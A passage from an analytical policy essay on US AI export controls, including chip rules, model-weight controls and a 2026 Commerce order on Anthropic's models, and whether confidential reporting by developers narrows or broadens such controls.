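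The argument is weak in practice because, in the model behind it, whoever receives the information also decides how carefully to build the AI. Anthropic built Fable 5 and chose its safeguards, while the government learned about them and could demand better ones, as it did in June 2026. Keeping the government uninformed would not have made Anthropic more careful.

In the models, neither side can weaken the other, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat capabilities, budgets and the available information as given, and list several of these assumptions as topics for further work. Chip controls, however, are meant to change a rival's capability. The formula s = Δ / e, in which safety equals the lead divided by enmity, illustrates a possible effect. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4. A control that doubles the lead allows safety of 0.8, but if it also doubles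 enmity, safety stays at 0.4.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In that case, chip controls could reduce danger by keeping China behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk only when enmity is low, and raises it when enmity is high. If a government antagonises its rival by widening its lead, the wider gap may therefore raise the risk instead of lowering it.

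Most of these models concern an accident that harms everyone, whereas BIS mainly feared theft and deliberate misuse. Keeping weights secret is itself a precaution against both. The models also predict that a threatened rival will cut back on safety. China's known responses were export bans, subsidies and limits on buying American chips, which are signs of rivalry but little evidence of how carefully Chinese laboratories test their AI systems.

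### Rivalry, theft, bargaining and a new president

Rivalry with China would have produced chip controls without any knowledge of particular models. It also explains why the controls outlasted a change of president. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the Trump administration dropped Biden's rule but kept its strategic aim of denying American AI technology to adversaries. Rivalry does not explain why that administration then agreed to let China buy the H200, or why it cut off British engineers' access to Anthropic's models.

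The weight control is consistent with a fear of theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought the risk of theft or diversion might be greatest for the largest and newest models, though its security conditions did not cover weights kept in the United States. Fear of theft may also have contributed to the Anthropic order. Hoefer mentions a report that officials were worried because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the report is true, Amazon's warning was only part of the reason officials acted.

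Bargaining explains the easing of controls better than anything officials learned about AI. The clearest example is the subsidiary rule, which BIS meant to close a loophole, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Between September 2025 and the rule's suspension that November, only China's rare-earth rules and the state of the negotiations changed, while the loophole remained as wide as before.

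BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 mostly because a new administration had taken office. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the withdrawal as a move from broad licensing towards narrower, risk-based controls.

But a change of president cannot explain the later reversal. Lutnick was commerce secretary when his department abandoned the control on weights, and 13 months later he signed an order that went further, covering use of the models as well as their weights. The same party was in power and still disliked Biden's rules, but Anthropic's models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon also began in that period, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is the best evidence in any of the cases that capabilities mattered independently of politics.

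### Which controls needed a confidential report

If nobody had ever told the government anything in confidence about an American AI model, the 2022 and 2023 chip controls would almost certainly have been the same, because no developer yet had to report and the rules were based on data sheets, trade and Chinese military plans. Nothing suggests that the H20 and H200 decisions depended on confidential reports either. The National Law Review interprets the November 2026 rule as a specific response to Chinese companies renting chips in South-East Asia, a pattern that anyone could see in the import figures.

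The weight control would probably have existed without confidential information too, though BIS might have written more cautiously that the next models "may" make attacks easier. Officials had the threshold from Biden's order and knew from published research the idea that compute predicts performance. They could infer the danger of diversion because anyone can copy a file of model weights. The main reason for doubt is the Energy Department's classified work on nuclear and biological risks. If a secret test persuaded reluctant officials that the danger was close, then without that test the rule might not have appeared in Biden's last week, and Trump's officials would have been very unlikely to issue it.

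The Anthropic order is the exception, because officials would have had no reason to call the company on 12 June without Amazon's warning. The order was also legally unusual enough to need a specific trigger. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department may never have treated a model itself as a controlled item.

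Even here, the decisive report came from Amazon rather than the developer, Anthropic. Biden's reporting requirement would not have covered that report, because the requirement applied to a company's own models. Anthropic's briefings to the government that spring may have helped officials understand Amazon's warning quickly, but Anthropic had also described its model's cyber abilities publicly.

The order depended more on the information reaching the government than on its being confidential. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, the company could have repaired the safeguards and the government would probably not have intervened. If Amazon had published its findings, officials would have learned of the weakness at the same time as attackers, and might have acted just as fast.

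### Whether better information narrows a control

People who favour reporting can accept all this and still argue, unlike those who fear it, that reports let officials restrict less, because officials who cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones restrict both. The moving threshold in the weight control followed this logic, but it could narrow the control only if somebody measured the open models.

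The Bureau of Industry and Security also used a lack of knowledge to justify a broad control. It expected that restricting the most advanced weights would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks" of each generation before the models spread worldwide. Companies would have had to wait while officials learned about those risks, though better information at the start could have let officials shorten the wait.

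The history of the Anthropic order supports this argument. Lutnick imposed the widest restriction when officials knew least and relaxed it in two steps after meetings and testing. The weaknesses that CAISI found in Anthropic's earlier models in 2025 had not led to an order.

However, information about how companies avoid a control has usually led officials to broaden it, as with the chip rules of 2023 and 2026. Information can broaden or narrow a control depending on what officials would do without it. Suppose one of ten models is dangerous, officials don't know which, and restricting a harmless model does 2 units of harm. Restricting all ten then does 18 units of harm. If misuse of the dangerous model would do 50 units, officials without a test should restrict all ten, and a reliable test lets them release nine. If misuse would do only 10 units, they should restrict none, and the same test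 leads them to restrict one. Information therefore narrows a control mainly when officials would otherwise have chosen a broad one. Trump's officials had favoured free release until they heard from Amazon, so in Anthropic's case the first report led them to impose a control and later reports led them to remove it.

Reporting also depends on how the government treats those who report. A company that sees a rival lose its best products within hours may share fewer doubtful results, or avoid looking for them. OpenAI chose to cooperate over GPT-5.6, but under the threat of similar treatment. Reporting would be less risky if a law specified what evidence justifies a restriction, or if developers had a fixed time to repair a weakness before officials act. However, officials would be unlikely to accept a delay when they feared an imminent attack.

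Controls can also reduce the information governments receive. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives activity to places where nobody can audit it. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Officials know much less about a model trained on smuggled chips than about one trained in a commercial data centre. But licensing creates records. BIS wanted its worldwide chip licences partly to see where advanced chips were and who used them. Under the November 2026 rule, it expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, according to the National Law Review.

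These cases probably understate how often reporting narrows controls. When officials read a test result and decide no restriction is needed, they usually publish nothing, so there is no rule to study. The public knows about CAISI's 2025 tests only because Anthropic chose to describe them.
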